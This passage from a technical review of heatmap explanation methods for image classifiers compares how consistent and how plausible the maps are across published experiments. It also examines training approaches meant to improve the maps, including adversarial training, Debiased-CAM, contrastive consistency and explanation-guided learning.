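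The theorem doesn't concern plausibility, because it involves no comparison between the scores and what people consider relevant. It isn't quite about fidelity either, since in the one-feature example a score of zero at x = 0 describes the slope exactly but provides no recourse. The proof also depends on the sign of the score. An ordinary heatmap that shows only how much a feature matters could give x the same positive value everywhere. It would be consistent, with no jumps, but nobody could use it to work out which way to change x.

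The theorem also leaves many models unaffected. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse and continuity are compatible if the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The method then points to the nearest acceptable input, which is always unique. They consider this condition very restrictive and expect conflicts in most models used in practice. But the existence of a jump doesn't determine how often a consistency test would encounter one, because inputs with two equally near solutions can be extremely rare and still lie close to many other inputs.

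The difficulty of choosing between two equally good answers carries over to heatmaps. One workaround Fokkema and colleagues suggest is to report every direction that works instead of picking one. For the classifier that takes the larger of two values, this corresponds to marking both lesions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result for features that carry overlapping information, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse which of the two it relies on more. A faithful ranking must then reverse too, while a stable ranking must stay the same, so no ranking that puts one feature above the other can be both faithful and stable. In this preprint, "stable" means unchanged by retraining, not by changes in the input. But the same argument applies to one model and two nearly identical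 images if the model relies more on the left lesion in the first image and more on the right lesion in the second.

The solution is again to allow a tie. Caraker and colleagues average the scores of many separately trained models, which gives equally relevant features roughly equal scores, and report that 25 models are enough to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. But the average describes the whole group of models, so a hospital that runs only one of them still wouldn't know which lesion its model had used.

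## Experiments that scored the same methods on both criteria

The examples so far used invented lesions and classifiers. To find out how consistency and plausibility relate in real heatmaps, researchers have to score the same methods on both, and few studies have done so.

### Seven methods on photographs with gaze maps

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network on 10,000 SALICON photographs and explained its decisions on 50 others. To measure stability, they made 50 slightly altered copies of each image and calculated the Lipschitz measure and LSS. To measure plausibility, they used correlation and similarity to compare each explanation map with the record of where people looked.

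Their seven methods include two not yet described, FEM (feature explanation method) and ML-FEM. FEM keeps only the unusually strong values in a network's feature maps, and ML-FEM does this at several layers. Neither uses the class score, so each gives an image the same map regardless of which label is being explained.

The table shows the average scores. Lower is better for the stability measures, and higher is better for the gaze measures. The "adversarial" copies are those chosen to lower the class score.

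| Method | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, adversarial | LSS, random | LSS, adversarial | Gaze correlation | Gaze similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ML-FEM | 1.86 | 8.20 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
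| FEM | 6.43 | 58.38 | 0.59 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.05 | 26.35 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on the Lipschitz measure but had the lowest gaze similarity. ML-FEM was clearly the most plausible. It ranked fourth on the Lipschitz measure with random copies and second with adversarial ones, so it was not unusually unstable.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then ranked the seven methods by steadiness and by plausibility, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the exact reverse of the other. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the rankings were unrelated. These figures are for random copies.

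| | Gaze correlation | Gaze similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | −0.29 (p = 0.53) | −0.50 (p = 0.25) |
| LSS | −0.29 (p = 0.53) | −0.21 (p = 0.64) |

None of the four correlations is close to statistical significance, though all are negative, which might suggest a trade-off. With only seven methods, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. By a standard approximation, an observed value of −0.29 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.6. The experiment therefore found no agreement between the two criteria, but it could easily have missed a strong trade-off or a fair amount of agreement.

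The correlations also depend heavily on which methods are included. The correlation between the Lipschitz measure and gaze correlation is −0.54 without Guided Backpropagation and −0.09 without the plain gradient. With all seven methods, switching to adversarial copies changes the Lipschitz correlation to −0.11 but strengthens the correlation between LSS and gaze correlation to about −0.58.

Plausibility has no settled measure, which is part of the difficulty. The rankings by gaze correlation and gaze similarity correlated at only 0.61, which was also not significant. If two measures of the same property agree only loosely, a real relationship between different properties would be hard to detect.

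Plausibility did correlate significantly with two tests of fidelity, at −0.79 with Average Drop and −0.86 with a related test that counts how often the class score rises when the unmarked areas are darkened. The methods closest to human gaze tended to do worst on these tests. But Xu-Darme and colleagues compared two measures of plausibility with eight measures of other properties, and about one in 20 such comparisons would be significant by chance. The dummy method Fake-CAM also scored best on Average Drop, so a poor score on that test may be weak evidence of low fidelity.

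The altered copies were also very close to the originals. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values, and the random copies were at an average Euclidean distance of about 306 from the originals. Changing roughly half of the values by one brightness level out of 255 would produce the same distance. Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel by 8 levels, and lowering an X-ray dose can change an image much more than that. A method that barely reacts to changes as small as those in the random copies could still be unreliable in a clinic.

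### Two methods on synthetic mammograms

The FDA researchers chose more realistic changes but tested only two methods. For *Evaluating Explainability*, they trained a detector on synthetic mammograms of fatty breasts containing lesions with a radius of 7 mm. The detector perfectly distinguished fatty breasts with lesions from those without, so they made the test harder by using 5 mm lesions. The test set had 150 images, half of which contained one lesion.

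One experiment used Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM to explain a lesion detector's output, then lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image and computed the heatmaps again. SSIM, mean squared error and IoU all fluctuated noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps matched the lesion's true position much better than Eigen-CAM's.

From this they conclude that "some explainability methods can be less plausible, even if they are consistent". The experiment doesn't demonstrate this, although it is true in general. For example, a map that always marks the same wrong corner would be consistent but implausible.

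The researchers set no threshold for consistency and leave that choice to whoever applies the framework, because different tasks may need different thresholds. Without one, a method can only be called consistent relative to the other method, and the researchers don't say in their text which of the two was more consistent. They stress how much the heatmaps varied, which sounds more like a failed consistency check than a passed one.

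The comparison also covers only two methods, so the rank correlation between consistency and plausibility could only be 1 or −1. Moreover, only Ablation-CAM uses the class score, and any difference in plausibility could come from this rather than from consistency.

Some of the changes were also too large for a consistency test. The researchers define consistency over small variations such as slight rotations, but they show a mammogram rotated by 50 degrees. Rotating an image doesn't automatically rotate a convolutional network's feature maps, so the detector may have used different tissue in the rotated mammogram. In that case, a faithful heatmap should differ from the original even after the evaluator rotates it back.

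Stable accuracy doesn't rule this out. If the detector gets 120 of the 150 images right both before and after the change, ten right answers may still have become wrong and ten wrong ones right. The heatmaps for those 20 images would then explain different decisions.

The researchers may also have measured the two criteria on different aspects of the heatmap. Their plausibility examples compare a square around the heatmap's hottest point with a square around the lesion. If they calculated the scores the same way, plausibility depended only on the position of the hottest point, while SSIM, the consistency measure, depends on the whole heatmap. A method could then score lower on consistency because the faint outer areas of its heatmaps varied, without any change in plausibility.

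The most useful result comes from their fidelity test, in which they removed the hottest region of each heatmap from the image and ran the detector again. Accuracy fell when they used Ablation-CAM to choose the region, but not when they used Eigen-CAM. The detector apparently relied on the regions that Ablation-CAM marked but not on those that Eigen-CAM marked. Eigen-CAM's low plausibility is therefore more likely to come from heatmaps that misrepresent what the detector used than from the detector using the wrong parts of the image. This isn't conclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, accuracy can fall for reasons other than a change in the detector's reasoning.

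The preprint of *Evaluating Explainability* suggests that Eigen-CAM is less plausible because its patterns are too broad for a small lesion. If so, its disadvantage should be smaller for larger lesions. Testing it on lesions of several sizes would show whether this is right.

### Earlier studies that measured steadiness differently

Arun and colleagues did set pass marks in an older study, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (final journal version 2021). They scored eight methods on chest X-rays, using test sets of 1,068 X-rays for collapsed lungs and 1,486 for pneumonia.

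Arun and colleagues compared maps of the same X-ray from different networks, rather than altering the images. They called a method repeatable if it gave similar maps for two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducible if it gave similar maps for two networks of different designs. They accept that explanations need not be the same across models, but they consider some similarity desirable.

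A method passed the localisation test if it beat the fixed average of other patients' annotations, and the repeatability test if its maps from the two networks had an average SSIM above 0.5. The table also includes the weight-randomisation test. Where the results for the two diseases differed, the table lists the one for collapsed lung first.

| Method | Localisation | Repeatability | Weight randomisation |
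|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Fail | Fail | Fail / pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Fail | Fail / pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail / pass |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail / pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Fail / pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Pass | Pass | Fail |

XRAI was the only method that passed on both localisation and repeatability, but it failed weight randomisation. Guided Grad-CAM was repeatable for both diseases but did not locate either well enough to pass. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation were also repeatable for pneumonia but failed to locate it well enough. These results support the FDA researchers' conclusion better than their own experiment does, although "consistent" here means that explanations stay similar from one network to another. No method passed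 on localisation but failed on repeatability.

The pass mark for repeatability was fairly arbitrary, because Arun and colleagues chose 0.5 as the midpoint between no similarity and identical maps. SSIM can also be high merely because both maps are blank in many places, since the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any window where both are blank. For comparison, the researchers trained two networks to outline collapsed lungs directly, and their outputs had an SSIM of 0.976, compared with 0.643 for XRAI. Much of this gap may come from large areas that both networks left blank. The outlining networks also located collapsed lungs better than XRAI did, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.404 out of 1 compared with 0.224. The fixed average map scored 0.142.

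The choice of pass mark probably also affected the weight-randomisation results. Guided Backpropagation failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues but passed those by Arun and colleagues for both diseases. Arun and colleagues used different images, and their pass mark was the typical similarity between maps of two different X-rays.

Poor localisation may not always have been due to the explanation methods either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. Much of the tube may lie outside the radiologist's outline, so a faithful map that marked it would get a lower localisation score. Arun and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test for it.

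In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge nine methods. In one survey, participants saw a photograph of an animal with four heatmaps, one for each of the network's top four labels, and tried to pick the heatmap for the correct label. In another, they saw heatmaps for five photographs of the same kind of bird and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the maps marked the same body parts.

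Grad-CAM came first in the first survey, where participants picked the right map 43.9% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and last in the second, where they rated its consistency 3.22. FullGrad, which also uses gradients from the network's intermediate layers, had the highest consistency rating, 4.51, but participants picked the right map only 23.7% of the time.

The surveys measured something different from the two criteria, so the apparent trade-off may not be between consistency and plausibility. Different photographs of a bird are not slightly altered copies of one image, so faithful maps might mark the beak in one photograph and the wing in another. Asking participants to pick the correct map also tests whether a method distinguishes between labels, because they could only guess if all four maps sensibly marked the whole animal. The surveys also covered different sets of photographs,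 and each had only about 20 to 25 responses.

In a later study of chest X-rays, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues did alter the images, so subtly that experts identified the altered X-rays less than 44.8% of the time. A radiologist would therefore probably outline the same area on both versions, as a fair consistency test requires. The study found that popular methods had weak sensitivity and robustness. In one case, the changes reduced a commercial prototype's accuracy measure by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps. Those heatmaps would have scored well on a consistency check even though the model performed worse.

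### Vision transformers and newer clinical work

Ayyar and colleagues applied the stability measures of Xu-Darme and colleagues to vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and process them through many layers. In each layer, several "heads" calculate in parallel how much attention to give every other patch when processing a given patch.

Four of the seven methods they tested build their maps from these attention values:

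- Attention Rollout averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the results together across layers, to estimate how much each patch contributes to the decision.
- SAW first weights the attention values by the gradient of the class score, then does the same.
- RFEM, which Ayyar and colleagues designed, keeps the heads separate and discards all but the unusually high values before combining them.
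- RFEM-Class, their other method, adds the class gradient to RFEM.

The table shows the results for MexCulture, the photographs of Mexican buildings.

| Method | Lipschitz | Gaze similarity | Gaze correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM | 1.76 | 0.661 | 0.450 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.34 | 0.647 | 0.410 |
| RFEM-Class | 3.59 | 0.667 | 0.489 |
| SAW | 3.79 | 0.655 | 0.458 |
| AttnLRP | 6.11 | 0.551 | 0.417 |
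| Grad-CAM | 6.22 | 0.567 | 0.388 |
| Gradient × Relevance | 13.51 | 0.625 | 0.447 |

This time, more stable methods tended to be more plausible. The rank correlation between stability and plausibility is 0.68 when plausibility is measured by gaze similarity, 0.32 when it is measured by gaze correlation, and 0.43 and 0.79 for the two other measures that Ayyar and colleagues used. Only the 0.79 correlation is significant at the 5% level, and testing four correlations makes it more likely that one would reach that level by chance.

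The agreement also depends heavily on the two new methods, which their designers had good reason to make do well on both criteria. Across the other five methods, the correlation between stability and gaze similarity is 0.5 on MexCulture and −0.1 on 1,000 SALICON images. Five methods are too few to establish whether the two measures agree.

SAW is Attention Rollout with the class gradient added, and RFEM-Class is RFEM with the same addition. On MexCulture, adding the gradient raised gaze correlation in both cases, but it also raised the Lipschitz score, meaning the maps became less steady. From Attention Rollout to SAW, gaze correlation rose from 0.410 to 0.458 and the Lipschitz score from 2.34 to 3.79. From RFEM to RFEM-Class, gaze correlation rose from 0.450 to 0.489 and the Lipschitz score from 1.76 to 3.59. On SALICON, SAW also scored higher than Attention Rollout on both measures, with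 a gaze correlation of 0.641 compared with 0.550 and a Lipschitz score of 3.23 compared with 1.53.

Across all the methods tested on MexCulture, the more plausible ones tended to be more consistent, but in each of these comparisons the more plausible method was less consistent. A likely reason is that the gradient directs the map towards the main object, where people look, but can change sharply between nearly identical images. These comparisons only suggest a trade-off, because the gains in plausibility on MexCulture were small compared with the variation between images. They are still better evidence than the overall correlation, because the methods in each pair differ in just one respect.

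A method's rank can also change with the network. Grad-CAM was the steadiest of the seven methods Xu-Darme and colleagues tested on a ResNet-50, but only sixth of seven on the transformer that classified MexCulture images. Some of this difference may be due to the other methods in each comparison and the images used.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods on transformers and convolutional networks, reports an even larger difference. VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. Its sensitivity to noise was 0.86 on one transformer, PVT-v2, and 73.5 on another, Swin-B. The Swin-B figure came from a single run, and a few images with extreme values accounted for most of it, so the two networks may have differed much less on most images.

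Clinical studies have also begun to examine both properties, though they do not always score each one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from images of blood cells, Grad-CAM maps of a vision transformer concentrated on the chromatin dot, a small part of the parasite that helps identify it, even when the researchers added noise. Similarity between maps stayed above 90% under mild changes, then fell as the images got worse and the model became less confident.

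This suggests that a map can remain both consistent and plausible when the changes are mild. However, the study bases its claim about the chromatin dot on example heatmaps, which are weaker evidence than an overlap score for every image. The drop in similarity under stronger changes may not be a fault, since a faithful map should change if a model that is performing poorly starts to use different parts of the cell.

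*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares explanation methods for transformers that classify breast MRI scans, testing them by replacing parts of the scan and measuring the effect on the model. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on what replaced the missing parts and on how the evaluator scored the effect, which is a reason for caution about any of these rankings. The paper also concludes that the quality of an explanation can't be assessed by judging its clinical plausibility.

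### From a ranking of methods to a single image

Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged each method's scores over all the images before comparing the methods. Their correlations therefore show whether steadier methods tend to produce more plausible maps, but not whether making the map of a particular image steadier would make it less plausible.

The earlier example, in which noise shifts the hot regions by 5 pixels, shows how different these questions are. Suppose one method always marks a 10 × 10 square and a second, steadier method always marks a 20 × 20 square. The table shows each method's plausibility for different mixtures of lesions, averaged over the original image and its noisy copy.

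| Images | Narrow map | Wide map |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions of 10 × 10 pixels | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Lesions of 20 × 20 pixels | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Half of each | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Four-fifths small, one-fifth large | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The steadier method, which produces the wide map, is less plausible for images with small lesions and more plausible for images with large ones. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, this method has the better average on both criteria, which hides the conflict in half the images. If four fifths of the images have small lesions, the averages show a conflict that is absent from the remaining fifth. The sign of the correlation between consistency and plausibility therefore depends partly on which images the researchers collected.

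Averages can also hide conflicts that come from the model. For the classifier that switches between two lesions when the image gets slightly grainier, the map that marks both lesions every time scores higher on both criteria than the faithful map. Consistency and plausibility rank these two methods the same way, but a map of this model can only do well on them by misrepresenting what the model used. Researchers who found a positive correlation between the criteria would miss this unless they also measured fidelity.

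Reanalysing the existing experiments could answer part of the question about single images. Xu-Darme and colleagues' design produces seven pairs of scores for each of the 50 photographs, one pair per method. An evaluator could calculate a rank correlation for each photograph instead of averaging first, then check whether most of the 50 correlations are negative and whether the negative ones tend to come from photographs of small objects. Each correlation would be very imprecise, but the overall pattern could still be informative.

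Even then, the seven methods would differ in many ways besides consistency. A cleaner experiment would vary one setting of a single method, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, and use the same image and model throughout. If plausibility fell as consistency rose, the change in setting would be the cause. Repeating the experiment on several networks would show whether the result depended on the model, as the figures for VarGrad suggest it might.

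## Training a model so that its maps satisfy both

These experiments all compared ways of explaining networks that were already trained. The alternative is to keep the explanation method and change the network. Only this can help when a classifier switches from a lesion to a label in the corner after noise is added, because faithful maps of that classifier can't be both consistent and plausible.

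But a network trained to produce better maps may not base its predictions on better evidence. Training could teach it to use the lesion, or only to produce maps that mark the lesion. To tell which, researchers can remove the lesion or the label from the image and see how the predictions change. They can also explain the network with a method that was not used in training and see whether the maps are still better.

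### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the predictions are wrong. Adversarial training does the same with images that have been altered to make the loss as high as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, x for a training image and y for its correct label. The change δ can move each pixel by up to ε. No formula gives the worst possible δ, so the training program searches for it:

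1. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, without going further than ε from the original.
3. Repeat this 20 or 40 times, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

A network trained this way has to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each image. Bhusal and colleagues expected this to make the maps steadier too, because their limit on gradient maps depends on how sharply the network's sensitivity changes. They tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST (tiny greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten classes of full-sized photographs). ε was about 25 brightness levels out of 255 on the first two datasets and one level on ImageNette.

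They also trained a third version of each network with a smoothing block near the start. The block blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. This should dampen small, rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient.

The table shows the results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is a Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. The last column is relative output stability, which is the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, so lower values are better.

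| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
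| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. Smoothing reduced these changes further, especially on ImageNette. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of that loss on Fashion-MNIST, four fifths on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10.

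On ImageNette, the only dataset with photographs of a realistic size, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing, and the network still misclassified most attacked images. The map scores don't reflect these errors, because Bhusal and colleagues calculated the scores only on images that all three versions of the network classified correctly.

### Why the two kinds of stability moved apart

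Bhusal and colleagues interpret the worse output-side stability as maps that fluctuate although the logits barely change. But the score could also get worse while the maps become steadier. Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so the same noise should move the logits less. If adversarial training reduced a map change of 0.4 and a logit change of 0.5 to 0.3 each, the ratio would rise from 0.8 to 1.0, which is a worse score even though the map changed less.

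Sparsity may also contribute. The measure uses fractional changes, so a tiny change in a pixel that started near zero counts as a large one, and sparse maps have many such pixels. Sparse maps also tend to have more blank areas, which can raise SSIM, the measure Bhusal and colleagues used for stability under noise. Sparser maps could therefore score better on SSIM and worse on the fractional measure even if the hot region moves just as far. Sparsity can't be the main explanation on ImageNette, where it hardly changed.

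The benefit of smoothing also depends on where the block is placed, which filter it uses, and which explanation method is applied. On CIFAR-10, placing the block later in the network made plain gradients slightly less stable than they were with adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a filter that takes the median of neighbouring values improved relative output stability for plain gradients to 10.01 (lower is better), which beat the ordinary network. For Integrated Gradients, the same filter worsened it from 9.19 to 11.94. Anyone who wants steadier maps would have to test several filters with the explanation method they plan to use.

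The networks themselves clearly changed, since Bhusal and colleagues explained all three versions with the same methods and both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack shifted. They also tested fidelity by removing the highest-scoring pixels and filling the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. The plain gradient maps of the smoothed networks did at least as well as those of the ordinary ones, with the largest gain on ImageNette, from 0.13 to 0.19. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, however, smoothing reduced the adversarially trained network's score from 0.31 to 0.28. These results don't show whether the networks came to rely more on the evidence a person would use.

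### Ratings of trust

The study comes closest to testing plausibility in a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. For each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they saw a plain gradient map from each version of the network, without knowing which version produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

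| Training | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When participants compared the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's. Some explained that the smoothed map matched the object better, so the ratings probably partly reflect plausibility. But nobody outlined the objects, and Bhusal and colleagues report no measure of overlap. Participants could also have rated a map highly because it looked clean.

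On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's maps made participants more willing to trust its classifications, even though it was about ten points less accurate than the ordinary network. The survey didn't reveal which network had produced each map, so participants couldn't have known this. The comparison still shows why trust ratings are a poor substitute for checking a map against an annotation, let alone against the model. The survey also left out ImageNette, where the loss of accuracy was greatest.

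### Whether robust networks have more faithful maps

Earlier researchers had noticed that the maps of robust networks look more sensible. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested whether these maps are also more faithful. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which uses a range of possible values for each weight instead of a single number. The networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs and three sets of medical images, and the researchers used six methods to explain the classifications.

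They first tried deletion and insertion, which gave contradictory rankings. Integrated Gradients came first on deletion for the ordinary network and last on insertion. Grad-CAM came first on insertion for all three networks, but on deletion it did worse than removing pixels at random. (They calculated Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, so this says little about Grad-CAM as people normally use it.)

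Nielsen and colleagues therefore designed a test that removes no pixels. They multiply the map by 0.1, add the result to the image, and repeat this several times. If the map is faithful, the largest changes should fall on the pixels that matter most, and accuracy should drop faster than when they add random noise instead.

Whether the robust networks were more faithful on this test depended on the dataset and the explanation method. The clearest exception was the Bayesian network, which did better than the others when explained with plain gradients.

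This test favours plain gradients, since a gradient by definition shows which small change to the image affects the output fastest. It may also disadvantage robust networks, because training on noisy images makes a network less sensitive to small changes like those the test makes. Nielsen and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each result by the result for random noise, but a network may not be equally robust to random noise and to the test's changes.

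Nielsen and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, so their finding doesn't carry over to it directly. The evidence on fidelity is somewhat more favourable for adversarially trained networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training mostly preserved or improved fidelity, and the earlier comparison of handwritten-digit networks in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* gave a similar result. Still, Nielsen and colleagues' main warning also applies to adversarial training: a robust network's map can look more sensible without being a better guide to what the network uses.

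### Training maps to survive blur

Adversarial training affects the maps only indirectly. Another approach adds the map to the loss, which then penalises the network when its map changes. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) does this for photographs that are blurred, wrongly coloured or too dark. In one example, an ordinary network still recognises a fish in a blurred photograph, but its Grad-CAM map highlights the man holding it.

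They first train an ordinary network on clean images and save its maps. A second network then learns from degraded copies, with the loss

L = classification loss + ω₁ × map loss + ω₂ × degradation loss

The map loss is the mean squared error between the second network's map of the degraded image and the first network's map of the clean one. The last term trains the second network to estimate how strong the blur or other degradation is, so that it can handle levels that vary from image to image. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much each term counts. The images need no annotation, because the maps of the clean images serve as the target.

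Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it correlates closely with the first network's map of the clean image, which this report calls consistency. On photographs from wearable cameras, ordinary training on blurred images raised this correlation by less than 44%, while adding the map loss raised it by up to 229%. Predictions on blurred images also improved.

The study also measured plausibility, which makes it one of the few to train for one criterion and score both. Thirty-two people marked the important cells of a 5 × 5 grid on ten clear photographs, and Zhang and colleagues correlated these selections with the maps. When the photographs were blurred, the ordinary network's maps kept 21% to 44% of the agreement with people that its maps of the clear photographs had, while the retrained network's maps kept 69% to 79%.

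Consistency and plausibility rose together, as expected when the clean map is already plausible. If the clean map had marked the man instead of the fish, the same training would have taught the second network to keep marking the man. The changes to the photographs were far larger than a consistency test usually allows: the stronger blur had a standard deviation of 32 pixels, on photographs at most 1,000 pixels wide or high.

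In a second survey, 155 people checked the network's labels against blurred photographs and maps. With moderate blur, they picked the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% with the retrained network's. With strong blur, the retrained network's maps didn't improve people's decisions, but people still rated those maps as more truthful and more helpful.

The second network evidently learned something about the images, because the map loss improved its predictions more than training on blurred images alone did. But Zhang and colleagues didn't remove the marked regions to test whether the network used them. They accept that the ordinary network's distorted maps accurately reflect its reasoning, so the problem in the fish example was the network, not Grad-CAM. They also warn that similar training could make an unfair model appear fair.

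### Training maps to move with the image

Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, trained networks so that their Grad-CAM maps would follow the image when it was shifted, flipped or enlarged. Simply penalising any mismatch doesn't work, because a map spread evenly over the image always matches. They therefore also required the maps of different images to differ. For each image, the added loss is

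−log [ e^(2·sim(a, b)) / (e^(2·sim(a, b)) + Σ e^(2·sim(a, c))) ]

Here a is the original map, shifted or flipped in the same way as the image, b is the map of the altered image, and the sum runs over the maps c of the other images processed at the same time. The similarity sim is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps with no pixels in common.

With 31 other images, the loss is 3.47 if maps of the same image are no more alike than maps of different images. It is 1.65 if a and b are identical and have nothing in common with the other images' maps. Training reduced the loss on new photographs from 3.15 to 2.64 for a ResNet-50. This suggests that the maps became more consistent, but part of the reduction could come from greater differences between the maps of different images.

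The network's maps also became more plausible, even though its training didn't use object locations. The share of the heatmap inside the box around the object rose from 54.8% to 71.8%, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. When Pillai and colleagues left out the comparison with other images, the maps spread across the picture and the share fell to 39.8%. This is the constant-map problem again, except that here the network learned to produce such maps during training.

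The benefit also depended on the weight given to the extra term. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, a moderate weight raised the share inside the box from the ordinary network's 54.5% to about 66%, but doubling that weight lowered it to 52.6%.

There are several reasons to doubt that the network's use of evidence changed as much as its maps:

- The networks trained with and without the comparison had almost the same accuracy, 74.6% and 74.8%, although one placed 72% of its heatmap inside the box and the other 40%. Training can evidently move a Grad-CAM map a long way at little cost to the predictions.
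- A second explanation method, which the training didn't use, put 74.8% of its heatmap inside the box before the training and 75.5% afterwards. It had less room to improve than Grad-CAM, but a large shift towards the object should still have been visible.
- On photographs of objects in unusual settings, such as a person riding a giraffe, the share inside the box rose from 51.7% to 74.2%. Accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%. A network that had stopped relying on the usual background should have coped better with these scenes, not worse.

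The training did change some of the network's behaviour. In Pillai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.5% in telling apart 200 bird species, and from 83.7% to 85.7% for types of aircraft. They suggest that forcing the maps of different images apart makes a network concentrate on distinctive details. They also describe the result as a model "tuned to be explainable for a given explanation method", which fits the weak effect on the second method.

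### Training maps to match an annotation

The most direct way to make maps plausible is to compare them with annotations during training. This is called explanation-guided learning. Its usual form adds a penalty for the map to the ordinary loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × map loss

where λ determines how much the map counts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested two versions of the map loss. "Invariance" is the share of the map's total score that lies outside the object. "Alignment" is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the object mask.

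These penalties favour different maps. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels and a map marks only 25 of them, all equally strongly. The invariance penalty is 0, because none of the map lies outside the object. The alignment penalty is 0.5, because the map misses most of the object. Alignment therefore also penalises a network that classifies an object from only a distinctive part, such as an aeroplane's wings.

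Two other objectives use the annotation to alter the training images rather than the map. "Sufficiency" trains the network on extra copies of the images in which only the object is visible. "Uncertainty" covers the object and trains the network not to favour any label. Dembinsky and colleagues also combined all four objectives.

They pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added shortcuts that gave away the label. The shortcuts were a coloured patch in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly. They tried a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and report that both led to the same broad conclusions.

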